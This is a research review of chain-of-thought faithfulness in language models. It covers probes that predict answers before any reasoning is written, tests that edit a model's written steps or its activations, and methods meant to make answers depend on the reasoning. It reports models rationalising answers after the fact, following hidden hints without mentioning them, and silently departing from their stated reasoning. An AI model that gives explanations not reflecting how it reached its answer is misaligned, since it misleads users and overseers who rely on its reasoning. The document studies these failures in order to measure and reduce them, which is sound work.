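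Other reasoning models do show early decisions that steering can change. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They used two sets of requests. Before the first thinking token, the AUC for predicting this choice was above 0.90 for both models on both sets. The AUC fell at a point about 5% of the way through the trace and recovered by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

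At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions made in thinking mode, while a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded that it couldn't play music. When it was steered towards a tool call, its reasoning included the same limitation but went on to justify setting the volume to 100.

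The type of decision may explain the contrast with Cox and colleagues better than the type of training. Esakkiraja and colleagues could also predict tool calls before the reasoning in GPT-OSS 20B, the same model whose answers Cox and colleagues could hardly predict on three of their four tasks. When a user asks about the weather and the model has a weather tool, the right choice is fairly obvious, whereas putting objects in order takes several steps.

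### What a probe may be detecting

A probe can succeed by picking up cues to the answer in the question. Mendi and Bent (2026) checked for this in *Why2Speak*, a study of when an assistant should join a group conversation and when it should stay silent. A probe of Qwen3-8B's activations before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference was within the margin of error. The probe's score therefore does not by itself show that the model was already leaning one way. A similar doubt applies to Jo's activation read-outs on the car-wash question.

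The model may also not use what the probe detects. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a November 2026 paper, describes a probe that predicted a problem's difficulty from activations at the prompt. Surface features of the problem explained about half of the variation in the probe's predictions. Pushing a Qwen model's activations along the probe's direction did not change the length of its reasoning.

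Steering and similar interventions can rule this out in particular cases. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers removed the direction associated with the answer from the activations of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. This changed whether the reply was right in up to 55% of cases on one test. A change that large suggests the direction matters, but damaging any important part of a network can also change its answers, so comparisons with random directions are useful.

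A less obvious possibility is that the probe detects the word the model is about to write. Reasoning often names several candidates before choosing one, and just before a name appears, the activations must contain the information needed to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several possible answers. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate, M, and another to predict the final answer, F.

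With K candidates, guessing gets F right 1/K of the time. M is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would get M right 1/(K − 1) of the time. The emission gap compares how far each probe beats its own baseline, averaged over the puzzles:

Emission gap = [accuracy(M) − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − 1/K]

| Model | Next candidate (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) | Emission gap |
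|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |

The activations strongly predicted the name coming next but barely predicted the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted the final answer no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. At that last position, the probe could have been detecting the next word, so testing only there could mislead a researcher into thinking it had found a decision.

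To check that their probe was not too weak to detect the final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for that answer to the activations. At a tenth of the signal's full strength, the probe's accuracy on Qwen rose from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe could still have missed an answer that the model represents in some other way.

The team found the opposite when it tested Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. The probe beat its baseline by 62.8 points for the final answer and only 23.0 points for the next option mentioned. It beat the baseline by 40.2 points even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the pattern, because the model, task,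 positions and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment.

The emission problem is less serious for Cox and colleagues because they probed their models well before the models wrote their answers. But the probe might still have detected the content of the first sentence of reasoning. If the model was about to write that iPhones did not exist in 1945, this alone would predict its answer, and the answer could still have depended on the written sentence.

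### When the answer settles within a trace

Even if a model has not settled on an answer at the start, it may do so long before its reasoning ends. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1 (671B parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B by cutting each reasoning trace at many points. At each point, they used a probe to predict the final answer, made the model answer immediately, and had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial text and report whether it indicated an answer yet.

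On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions often need several steps, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how fast the probe and Gemini improved over the trace. A difference of zero means that the answer became predictable from the text as fast as from the activations. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on the harder questions.

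Some of the later text reflected actual reasoning. In 215 of 522 MMLU replies, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those replies averaged 0.020 signs of reconsideration per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. When asked what a line of Python 3 code prints, the model first favoured the Python 2 answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote about the difference between the versions. Across all replies, though, the researchers found that such remarks did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction.

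Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They cut the trace after each sentence i, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The size of the largest increase in confidence is more informative than the existence of a boundary, since every trace has a largest increase. In GPT-OSS 20B, it was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest, which means that confidence usually jumped at one sentence instead of building up gradually. The boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B.

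To check that the text before the boundary mattered more, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers also cut off the rest of the trace when they altered the earlier part, so the model had no chance to correct the errors.

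Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the boundary falls depends more on the model family than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty. The two studies selected different traces. Scalena and colleagues left out every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, which removed most cases where the answer could have been settled from the start. Their results therefore show that a model can need the first half of its reasoning but not the second.

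The decision seemed to form much later in Mendi and Bent's experiment. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, close to the text-only classifier's 0.631, and then reached 0.976 at the end. When Mendi and Bent trained a version of the same model to decide without reasoning, the AUC was already 0.997 at the prompt. So training can change when a decision becomes predictable, even on the same task.

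The high figure at the end is weak evidence that the model decides late, because by then it may have written its conclusion or be about to. The long flat stretch is more informative, but it comes from only 196 examples and from probes that look at one token at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that such probes performed near chance on their traces, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded. A decision could therefore have formed earlier undetected. Mendi and Bent also found a modest early signal when they used full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

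### Where post-hoc reasoning is likely

A reason-first format is most likely to produce post-hoc reasoning when the model can already answer well without writing anything. The evidence suggests that this includes recall questions, familiar social judgements, and simple choices such as whether a request matches an available tool. Larger models can answer more questions directly, so the same template may shape how a small model reaches its answer but not how a large one does. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues could predict the answer at the start of the reasoning more accurately for larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family.

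Post-hoc reasoning is least likely when each step needs the result of the one before. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict models' answers from their activations on 12 tasks. In one task, the model counted through a sequence to determine whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times. The probe's accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then exceeded 90%. On simpler tasks, the early activations contained a rough indication of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a plan for the reasoning that follows.

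A suggested answer in the prompt increases the risk that a model settles on its answer before writing its reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added hints such as "An expert indicates the answer is A" to multiple-choice questions. Models switched to the suggested answer more often on everyday-knowledge questions than on algebra problems. They switched most often when the hint presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply and asked it to explain its reasoning. Among replies that never mentioned the hint, probes could predict before any reasoning was written whether the model would switch. Their predictions were about as good as those another model, GPT-5-nano, made after reading the complete reasoning.

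Developers usually can't probe a commercial model, but they can use their own questions to compare its reason-first answers with the ones it gives when forced to skip the reasoning. If the two nearly always agree, the model probably doesn't need the written reasoning to reach its answers. Even then, a mistake in the reasoning can lead the model from a correct answer to a wrong one, as the altered reasoning did with the anachronisms.

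## Whether changing the written steps changes the answer

An intervention test keeps the question fixed, changes the written reasoning and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the new reasoning contains, the model isn't using the text. As with the anachronism questions, a changed answer shows that the model responds to the text but doesn't show that it needed the original reasoning.

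### Tests on free-form reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for these tests. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight multiple-choice tasks and interfered with its reasoning in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
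- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced all of the reasoning with dots.

The dots gave the model extra tokens without content and did not raise accuracy. Rewording the steps barely changed accuracy, so the model's choice of words probably did not encode hidden useful information.

The effect of cutting the reasoning short varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the model's answer with the full reasoning differed from its answer without any reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of elementary science questions, it differed less than 10% of the time. Answers did not always depend most on the reasoning in the tasks where reasoning improved accuracy most. On a test of logical reasoning, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting the steps short or adding mistakes to them affected the model's answers more than on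 any other task except algebra. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning.

It is hard to say what the new answer should be after a step in free-form reasoning is changed. In one problem, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. This counts as a changed answer in the test, but so would any other wrong option.

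More structure can make a model depend more on what it writes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting a model's written reasoning changed its answer much more often when the reasoning broke the question into parts than when it was an ordinary chain of thought. This measure again counts any change in the answer, whether or not the new answer is correct.

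### Records with one correct consequence

A structured record allows a stricter test when a rule determines the answer from it. Suppose a rubric has three items, worth 2, 2 and 1 points, and the model ticks all three and gives a grade of 5. A teacher then unticks one of the two-point items and asks for the grade again. The grade should now be 3. If the model still writes 5, it has ignored the edit. If it writes 4, it has responded to the edit without following the rubric, but a test that only checks whether the grade changed would still pass it.

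Let C(M) be the answer that the rule gives for the record M. The test then has two parts:

Self-consistency: Y = C(M)

Post-edit consistency: Y* = C(M*)

In the example, the model is self-consistent because 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, but it fails after the edit. The teacher would have no reason to suspect this failure from the original reply alone.

In March 2026, Somov and colleagues applied this test to 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, without thinking mode. Each model first produced its own record and answer. The researchers replaced wrong records with the correct one, and in correct records they planted an error that changed the implied answer. They put the edited record at the start of the model's reply, up to a label such as "Final grade:", and the model completed the reply. The original question stayed in the prompt, and the standard prompt contained no warning that the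 record might be edited.

In one chemistry example, the model marked seven of eight rubric items as true and gave a grade of 7, since each item is worth one point. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model correctly lowered the grade to 6.

The table averages the results over all 12 models. The last column gives the share of items on which a model was consistent both before and after the edit.

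| Task and record | Self-consistent | Consistent after the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers, rubric (RiceChem) | 63.3% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Checking claims, yes-or-no questions (AVeriTeC) | 69.8% | 54.6% | 45.6% |
| Checking statements against a table, query (TabFact) | 29.2% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Predicting a program's output, trace of its variables (CRUXEval) | 46.3% | 30.3% | 22.8% |

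Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns. They put it at around 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks, and it is smaller on TabFact. Their averages appear to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. With it included, the gaps are about 18 points for chemistry, 24 for claims, 24 for programs and 7 for tables.

Some of this gap comes from mistakes in applying the rule rather than from ignoring the edit. Suppose a model always tries to follow its record but misapplies the rule 20% of the time. It would be consistent on 80% of items before the edit and 80% after it. If the mistakes are independent, it would be consistent both times on only 64%, a gap of 16 points. Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. On that comparison, consistency falls by about 6 points for chemistry, 15 for claims and 16 for programs. It rises for tables, probably because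 models often wrote queries that were faulty or hard to evaluate, and did better with one the researchers supplied.

Some of the fact-checking errors may instead come from the model using the wrong rule to combine "yes" and "no" answers. The chemistry prompt tells the model to count the true items, but the fact-checking prompt says only to base the verdict on the checklist, so the model has to infer the rule from worked examples.

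The clearest evidence that models can answer without relying on their written trace comes from code. Qwen3-32B's answers were consistent with its own trace on 66% of the programs, but they were consistent both before and after the trace was edited on only 24%. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 74% and 16%. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, followed the edited trace 17% of the time, compared with 26% for the smallest Qwen model. A large model can work out the result of a short program directly from the code, so it has less need of the trace.

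### Whether a model should follow a false edit

One of the programs adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 3, the correct trace has y = 4, and the program returns 8. The researchers changed the trace to y = 7, which makes 14 the expected answer. But the code is still in the prompt and still returns 8, so a model that writes 8 fails the test even though it has answered the user's question correctly.

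This objection is strong for code, where the edit contradicts something the model can check. It is weaker for the teacher's rubric, because the teacher may have the authority to decide whether an item deserves credit, and a model that keeps the old grade silently overrides that decision. Whether a model should follow an edit therefore depends on what the edit represents, which the standard prompt did not specify.

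In fact-checking in particular, a model would often have been right to ignore its checklist and go back to the claim. Across the 11 models that Somov and colleagues tested both ways, accuracy on claims averaged 82% without a checklist and 61% with one.

If a model rejects a written step without saying so, its explanation misleads the reader, even when the rejection is justified. In the code example, the trace has y = 7 and the answer below it is 8, so the trace no longer explains the answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 reasoning models by inserting flawed reasoning at the start of the model's thinking and checking whether the rest of the reply was consistent with it. A model could depart from the flawed reasoning and still pass this check if it identified the flaw.

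By the researchers' full measure, 49.7% of the replies were unfaithful, mostly because parts of the reply contradicted each other after the insertion. Models did worst on code and mathematics. The researchers attribute this partly to silent corrections, in which a model follows the flawed reasoning for a while and then gives the right answer without explaining the change. The 49.7% may be somewhat too high, because the measure also counts a reply as unfaithful if the insertion doesn't change the position taken in the reasoning or the answer. This would include replies that openly reject the flaw and keep the original answer.

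### Corrections and planted errors

Somov and colleagues found that most models followed planted errors more often than corrections, especially in chemistry and with tables. The difference was smallest for fact-checking, where some models showed little or none. These results suggest that models don't ignore edits only because the edits are false. If that were the only reason, they should readily follow corrections, which bring the record into line with the question and leave no conflict to resolve.

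This only partly answers the objection, because the two kinds of edit were made to different items. The researchers corrected records that the model had got wrong and planted errors in records that it had got right, so the corrected items were probably harder. A model might follow edits less often on hard items, whether the edit corrects an error or adds one.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, provide evidence that changing the written steps can change the answer. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked operations, then changed one intermediate value in the problem itself and calculated the new correct answer. Because they did not edit reasoning that the model had written, the results only partly apply to that case.

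GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of 1,000 original problems. After the edit, it gave the right answer in 50.7% of all cases and in 58.1% of the cases where it had solved the original. These figures imply a rate of about 43%, roughly 15 points lower, where it had got the original wrong.

Pan and Pan found that 42.8% of the 7.4-point difference between 58.1% and 50.7% was associated with the number of operations that could be edited, a rough measure of difficulty. They could not attribute the rest. All four models that made some mistakes on the original problems showed a difference in the same direction, but it was statistically significant in only two. Harder items could therefore explain part of the asymmetry that Somov and colleagues found, but nobody has measured how much.

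The edits may also have differed in size. In the printed chemistry examples, the planted error changed one rubric item, while the correction changed two. A fairer experiment would give models two edits of each wrong record: the correct version and a different wrong version with the same number of changes. If models still followed the correct version less often, difficulty could not be the reason.

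### Editing the text or the activations

A model that changes its answer after a text edit may be reacting to the contradiction the edit introduced. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore compared text edits with changes to the model's activations. Their problems were chains of two to six lookups with made-up words. The model might have to find the word linked to one word, then the word linked to that, and so on, stating each result as it went.

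To test a step, the researchers ran a version of the problem in which that step led to a different word. They recorded the activations at that word and copied them into the original run at the place where the model stated the original result, leaving the text unchanged. They knew the rest of the chain, so they could predict which final answer the change should produce.

In Qwen3-4B, copying the activations produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied them to a random position. Editing the text of the same steps produced that answer in 88.2% of cases. The gap between the two methods was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for problems with two steps, compared with 6.6 points for those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much models rely on their steps.

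That conclusion may be too strong, since copying activations has limits. Even when the researchers copied the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. Measured against that figure, copying the stated step had most of the effect the method could have. The copy also affected only one layer at a time, while a text edit changes everything the model computes from that word. The true figure could lie between the results of the two methods.

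The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps, with 54.8% for activations and 67.6% for text. The activation figure fell from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six. This differs from the code results, where greater ability seemed to reduce dependence on the record. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a model can't recall facts about made-up words and following a long chain in one go is hard, so even the stronger model needed its steps. A short program is easier to run without a written trace.

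### Asking for more dependence

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to follow the record, and Somov and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt that do this. In the milder one, they warned the model that someone might have altered the record and told it to prioritize the record over the original context. In the stronger one, they called the record "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

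The table shows how often two of the models were consistent both before and after the edit. The last column gives the results of preference training, a separate remedy discussed below.

| Model and task | Standard prompt | Strongest prompt | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 52% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B, claims | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, tables | 19% | 19% | 26% |
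| Qwen3-8B, programs | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, claims | 26% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tables | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programs | 22% | 25% | 34% |

The prompts did not work reliably in these two models, but some larger models responded much better on claims. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3-32B rose from 50% to 76% and Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 75%. These models may have ignored edits partly because they treated them as errors, and followed them once told that the edits might be deliberate. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original claims fell from 72% to 58%, perhaps because it then followed its own faulty checklists too.

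Formatting can distort such results. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on claims fell from 40% with the standard prompt to zero with the strongest one. A model choosing between two verdicts should not be wrong every time, so the scoring program probably could not read its replies.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested another kind of instruction. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to classify 100 film reviews as positive or negative and to explain, for each step, why it was necessary and what would change without it. They then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, a rate they call necessity. Necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% for the standard prompt. The model wrote more steps, 17.6 on average instead of 12.3, but its answers depended on them about as little as before.

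A difference of 1.3 points is too small to interpret here. The paper gives figures of both 10.8% and 11.9% for the same model and task with its ordinary prompt, so results for that prompt alone vary by almost as much. Another prompt, which told the model to break down the signs of sentiment one by one, had a larger effect. Necessity rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%, and greater dependence on the steps doesn't help users if the steps lead to more wrong answers.

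Low necessity does not prove that reasoning is "decorative", the word Basu and Chakraborty often use for it. In the museum example, a model might write "60 − 12 = 48" and then check that 80% of 60 is 48. Deleting either line leaves the other, so neither is necessary, although the model may have used both. Basu and Chakraborty dismiss this objection for GPT-5.4, whose necessity on film reviews was 0.1%. They argue that redundancy could explain such a low figure only if the model had at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. This reverses their own inequality, which sets an upper limit on the number of routes, and two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero.

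The paper's other results also suggest that redundancy matters. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of grade-school mathematics problems when asked for the answer alone and 96% with reasoning, but deleting a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The model needed to write out some reasoning but rarely depended on any single step. Deleting a step mattered more when reviews contained conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. On these reviews, three models that had depended little on individual steps for ordinary reviews had a necessity of 28% to 35%.

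High necessity scores need checking too. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest necessity score on film reviews, 88.3%, which the paper presents as evidence of genuine reasoning. But when the researchers showed the model only one of its steps, it gave its original answer just 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers should match the original about half the time. Perhaps o4-mini often gave no readable answer after the researchers altered its reasoning. If the scoring counted those replies as changed answers, it would also have inflated the necessity score.

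### Letting a program take the last step

If a rule determines the answer, a program can apply it. In the rubric example, the model would fill in the three items and pass them to a calculator, which would add the points. After the teacher's edit, the calculator would return 3 every time, as long as the model gave it the edited rubric.

Somov and colleagues tested this arrangement by telling models to send the record to a tool instead of working out the answer themselves. In most combinations of model and task, the gap between self-consistency and consistency on both occasions fell below 3 points. On claims, it was 3 points or less for every model. Some small models still had trouble copying the chemistry rubric into the required format, and gaps of 26 points remained for Gemma 2 2B and 18 points for Falcon 3 3B.

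The paper draws different conclusions from similar drops in the gap. It concludes that models had mainly struggled to apply the rule in tasks such as chemistry, but that in code they had bypassed the trace and worked from the program. The tool can't distinguish these explanations, because it removes both problems at once by no longer requiring the model to calculate the answer or letting it choose one.

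Consistency with the record also did not make the answers more accurate. Average accuracy in chemistry was 29% with the tool and 28% without it. With the tool, accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on claims, from 49% to 28% on tables and from 40% to 30% on programs, probably because the tool applies a faulty record exactly. Without the tool, a model could write a faulty query and still give the correct verdict by reading the table.

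The tool also does not show that the model derived the record honestly, because it secures the link from M to Y but does not test the link from X to M. A model might form the impression that an essay deserves 5 points and then tick whichever items add up to 5. The calculator would return 5, and the grade would depend entirely on the ticked items, but those items would not reflect how the model judged the essay.

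To test that link, an experimenter would have to edit the essay. If a student earns a tick worth two points for naming a cause, deleting the sentence that names it should remove that tick and leave the others unchanged. If several unrelated ticks changed so that the total matched the grader's new overall impression, the ticks would be a justification for the grade, not its basis. Adding a hint to the prompt could provide a similar test.

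The tool is useful to developers even without such a test. It removes arithmetic mistakes from the last step and ensures that human corrections take effect. People also have less to check, because any remaining error must be in the record, the copy the model passes on, or the rule.

### Training models to use their steps

Training can also make a model follow edits without a tool. Somov and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one reply in each pair. The preferred reply followed the edited record, and the other kept the old answer.

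As the table above shows, the training helped in most cases, but the gains varied widely. Qwen3-8B improved by 21 points in chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12 points on programs, but its results there differed considerably between training runs, mainly because the model did not always follow the output format.

The exception was Qwen3-8B on claims. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and its self-consistency (how often its answer matched its checklist) rose from 72% to 93%. But the share of items on which it was consistent both before and after someone changed the checklist went from 31% to 29%. A developer who checked only the first two measures would have seen a large improvement and missed that the model still did not reliably change its verdict when the checklist changed.

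Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's reasoning less faithful. *RFEval* tests two model families after training on written examples, and again after reinforcement learning is added. The reinforcement learning lowered the faithfulness score from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo 3 7B. Such training rewards a correct answer even when it is inconsistent with the model's reasoning.

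In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to depend more on individual steps. They replaced a step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They then trained the model on continuations where the replacement had clearly disrupted the answer, and added the correct answer to some of those continuations to protect accuracy.

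The faithfulness score rose by between 48% and 1,722%, with the largest percentages coming from scores that started near zero. Mistral-7B's score on questions with unstated steps rose from 0.07 to 0.72 on a logarithmic scale, which means that replacing a step typically made the original answer about 7% less likely before training and about 50% less likely after. The score also rose when the researchers cut the reasoning short, so the models had not just learned to react to irrelevant facts.

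Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but on grade-school mathematics Mistral-7B scored 41% after the training, compared with 50% for the baseline, and the margins of error do not overlap. The training itself may create this risk, because a model that learns to follow a disrupted step may become less likely to notice and correct its own mistakes.

### Blocking the direct route

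Training encourages a model to use its reasoning, but the question stays in view when it answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combined training with a restriction on what the model can draw on. Their aim, in the notation used here, is:

P(Y | X, M) = P(Y | M)

Once the reasoning is fixed, the question should have no further effect on the answer. The researchers added three kinds of training examples to the ordinary ones. Some paired a question with reasoning that led to a different answer, which the model had to give. Others added a misleading hint to the question but kept the reasoning and the answer the same. The rest left out the question, so the model had to answer from the reasoning alone.

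When the model writes its answer, the researchers block it from using the question by setting the attention scores between the answer and the question to minus infinity. The same method stops a model from using later tokens. The model can still use its reasoning and, in multiple-choice tasks, the options.

The experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The method's combined score on four intervention tests was on average 37% higher than the best alternative in each case. Its accuracy averaged 74.88%, compared with 74.80% for the alternatives. The table separates the two parts of the method for Llama 3.1 8B on the harder of two sets of science questions.

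| Version | Combined faithfulness score (maximum 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.297 | 86.2% |
| Training only | 0.320 | 88.8% |
| Restriction only | 0.630 | 84.4% |
| Both | 0.650 | 86.8% |

Nearly all of the gain in faithfulness came from the restriction, and the training seems to have offset the small loss of accuracy that came with it. Part of the gain follows from the design, because two of the four tests remove some or all of the reasoning, which leaves a model that can't see the question with little to answer from. The higher score confirms that the restriction makes the answer depend on what comes between the question and the answer, but not that the answer depends on the words themselves.

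The difference matters because the model could see the question while it wrote its reasoning. The activations at those reasoning tokens can therefore carry information missing from the written text, such as details of the question or even an answer the model had already reached. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their restriction does not prevent this. Removing the question and having the model read only the text of its reasoning would prevent it, but they report that this gave lower accuracy and lower faithfulness scores than their method.

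The restriction was also less effective on yes-or-no questions, where the model still needed to see the statement it was judging. In one test, the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and swapped the question, which should not change the answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 48% of the time with the full method, up from 38% without it, and Qwen3-8B changed its answer 37% of the time, up from 20%. Seeing the statement may have let the models answer without relying on the reasoning.

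## What readers can learn from a structured explanation

A common objection to templates and schemas is that they only make rationalisation easier to read, because headings such as "Facts" and "Assumptions" make a reply look careful even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested explanations in which a model edits a text to show what would have changed its own classification, for example by replacing the words that made a film review positive. When the prompt told the model to pick out the words that looked like evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to human explanations, but less faithful to how the model classified texts. The paper concludes that the edits reflected the structure of the prompt.

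But readers use explanations for more than one purpose, and not every purpose requires a faithful one. In the museum example, a visitor who is told that six tickets cost 48 euros could use the written steps to:

- check the calculation, which is right or wrong however the model reached its answer
- predict what the model would answer for other groups, such as 80 euros for ten people or 40 euros for four
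- learn whether the 48 came from the calculation or from the earlier remark "last time we paid 48".

A rationalisation is good enough for checking the arithmetic, but it is less reliable for prediction and wrong about what caused the answer.

### Finding errors in the stated steps

Listing the steps helps a reader find a false one but not a missing one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to disqualify it. Gemma 4 12B explained the rejection by citing the assets and the correct regulation. What it wrote about the assets was true, but it left out the home, which would still disqualify the family if it reduced its assets and applied again.

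Arunkumar gives an exact condition for when an explanation can help. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a rejection, and let C be the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites. Changing the facts in C can reverse the decision only if C shares at least one fact with every set:

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

For the family, R₁ contains the assets, R₂ contains the home, and C contains only the assets. C and R₂ do not overlap, so acting on the explanation cannot work.

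Arunkumar applied this condition to explanations that 20 models wrote for decisions by seven rule systems covering government benefits and access to computer resources. Most of the explanations cited a real reason. But when a rejection had several reasons and the explanation gave one of them in full, acting on the explanation would still have left the person rejected 37% of the time.

Three AI judges then rated 2,800 of these explanations from 1 to 5. They assessed whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. The AUROC columns show how well each rating separated explanations that could reverse the decision from those that could not.

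| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUROC, "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges had some grounds for passing so many explanations, since most cited a real reason. But their truth ratings also barely separated real reasons from mistaken ones. The question about acting on the explanation probably worked better because a judge can't answer it without going back to the rules the explanation left out. That question was not enough for the Qwen judge, so a developer would need to test a judge on cases with known outcomes before relying on it.

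The content a prompt asks for also matters. Asking for every rule behind the rejection raised the share of explanations a person could use to reverse it by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that started below 90%. The explanations also became longer and usually included more irrelevant facts. Asking three smaller models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. A rejection letter template would therefore probably help more if it had a line for "all rules that apply" than if it had one for "what you can do".

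Even a complete list of rules may not be enough, because an explanation meets the condition if some change to the cited facts would work. For the three smaller models, 25% to 34% of explanations met the condition, but only 17% to 21% led to approval when Arunkumar applied the specific changes the models proposed.

The rule systems made all of these decisions, and the models only explained them. The experiment therefore measures how useful an explanation is to the person who receives it, not how faithfully a model reports its own reasoning.

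### Predicting answers to similar questions

The most favourable evidence comes from tests of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. The researchers then chose a similar profile from the same data, differing in at most two features. Another AI model, the observer, predicted the first model's answer for this new profile, once without the explanation and once with it.

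An observer that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

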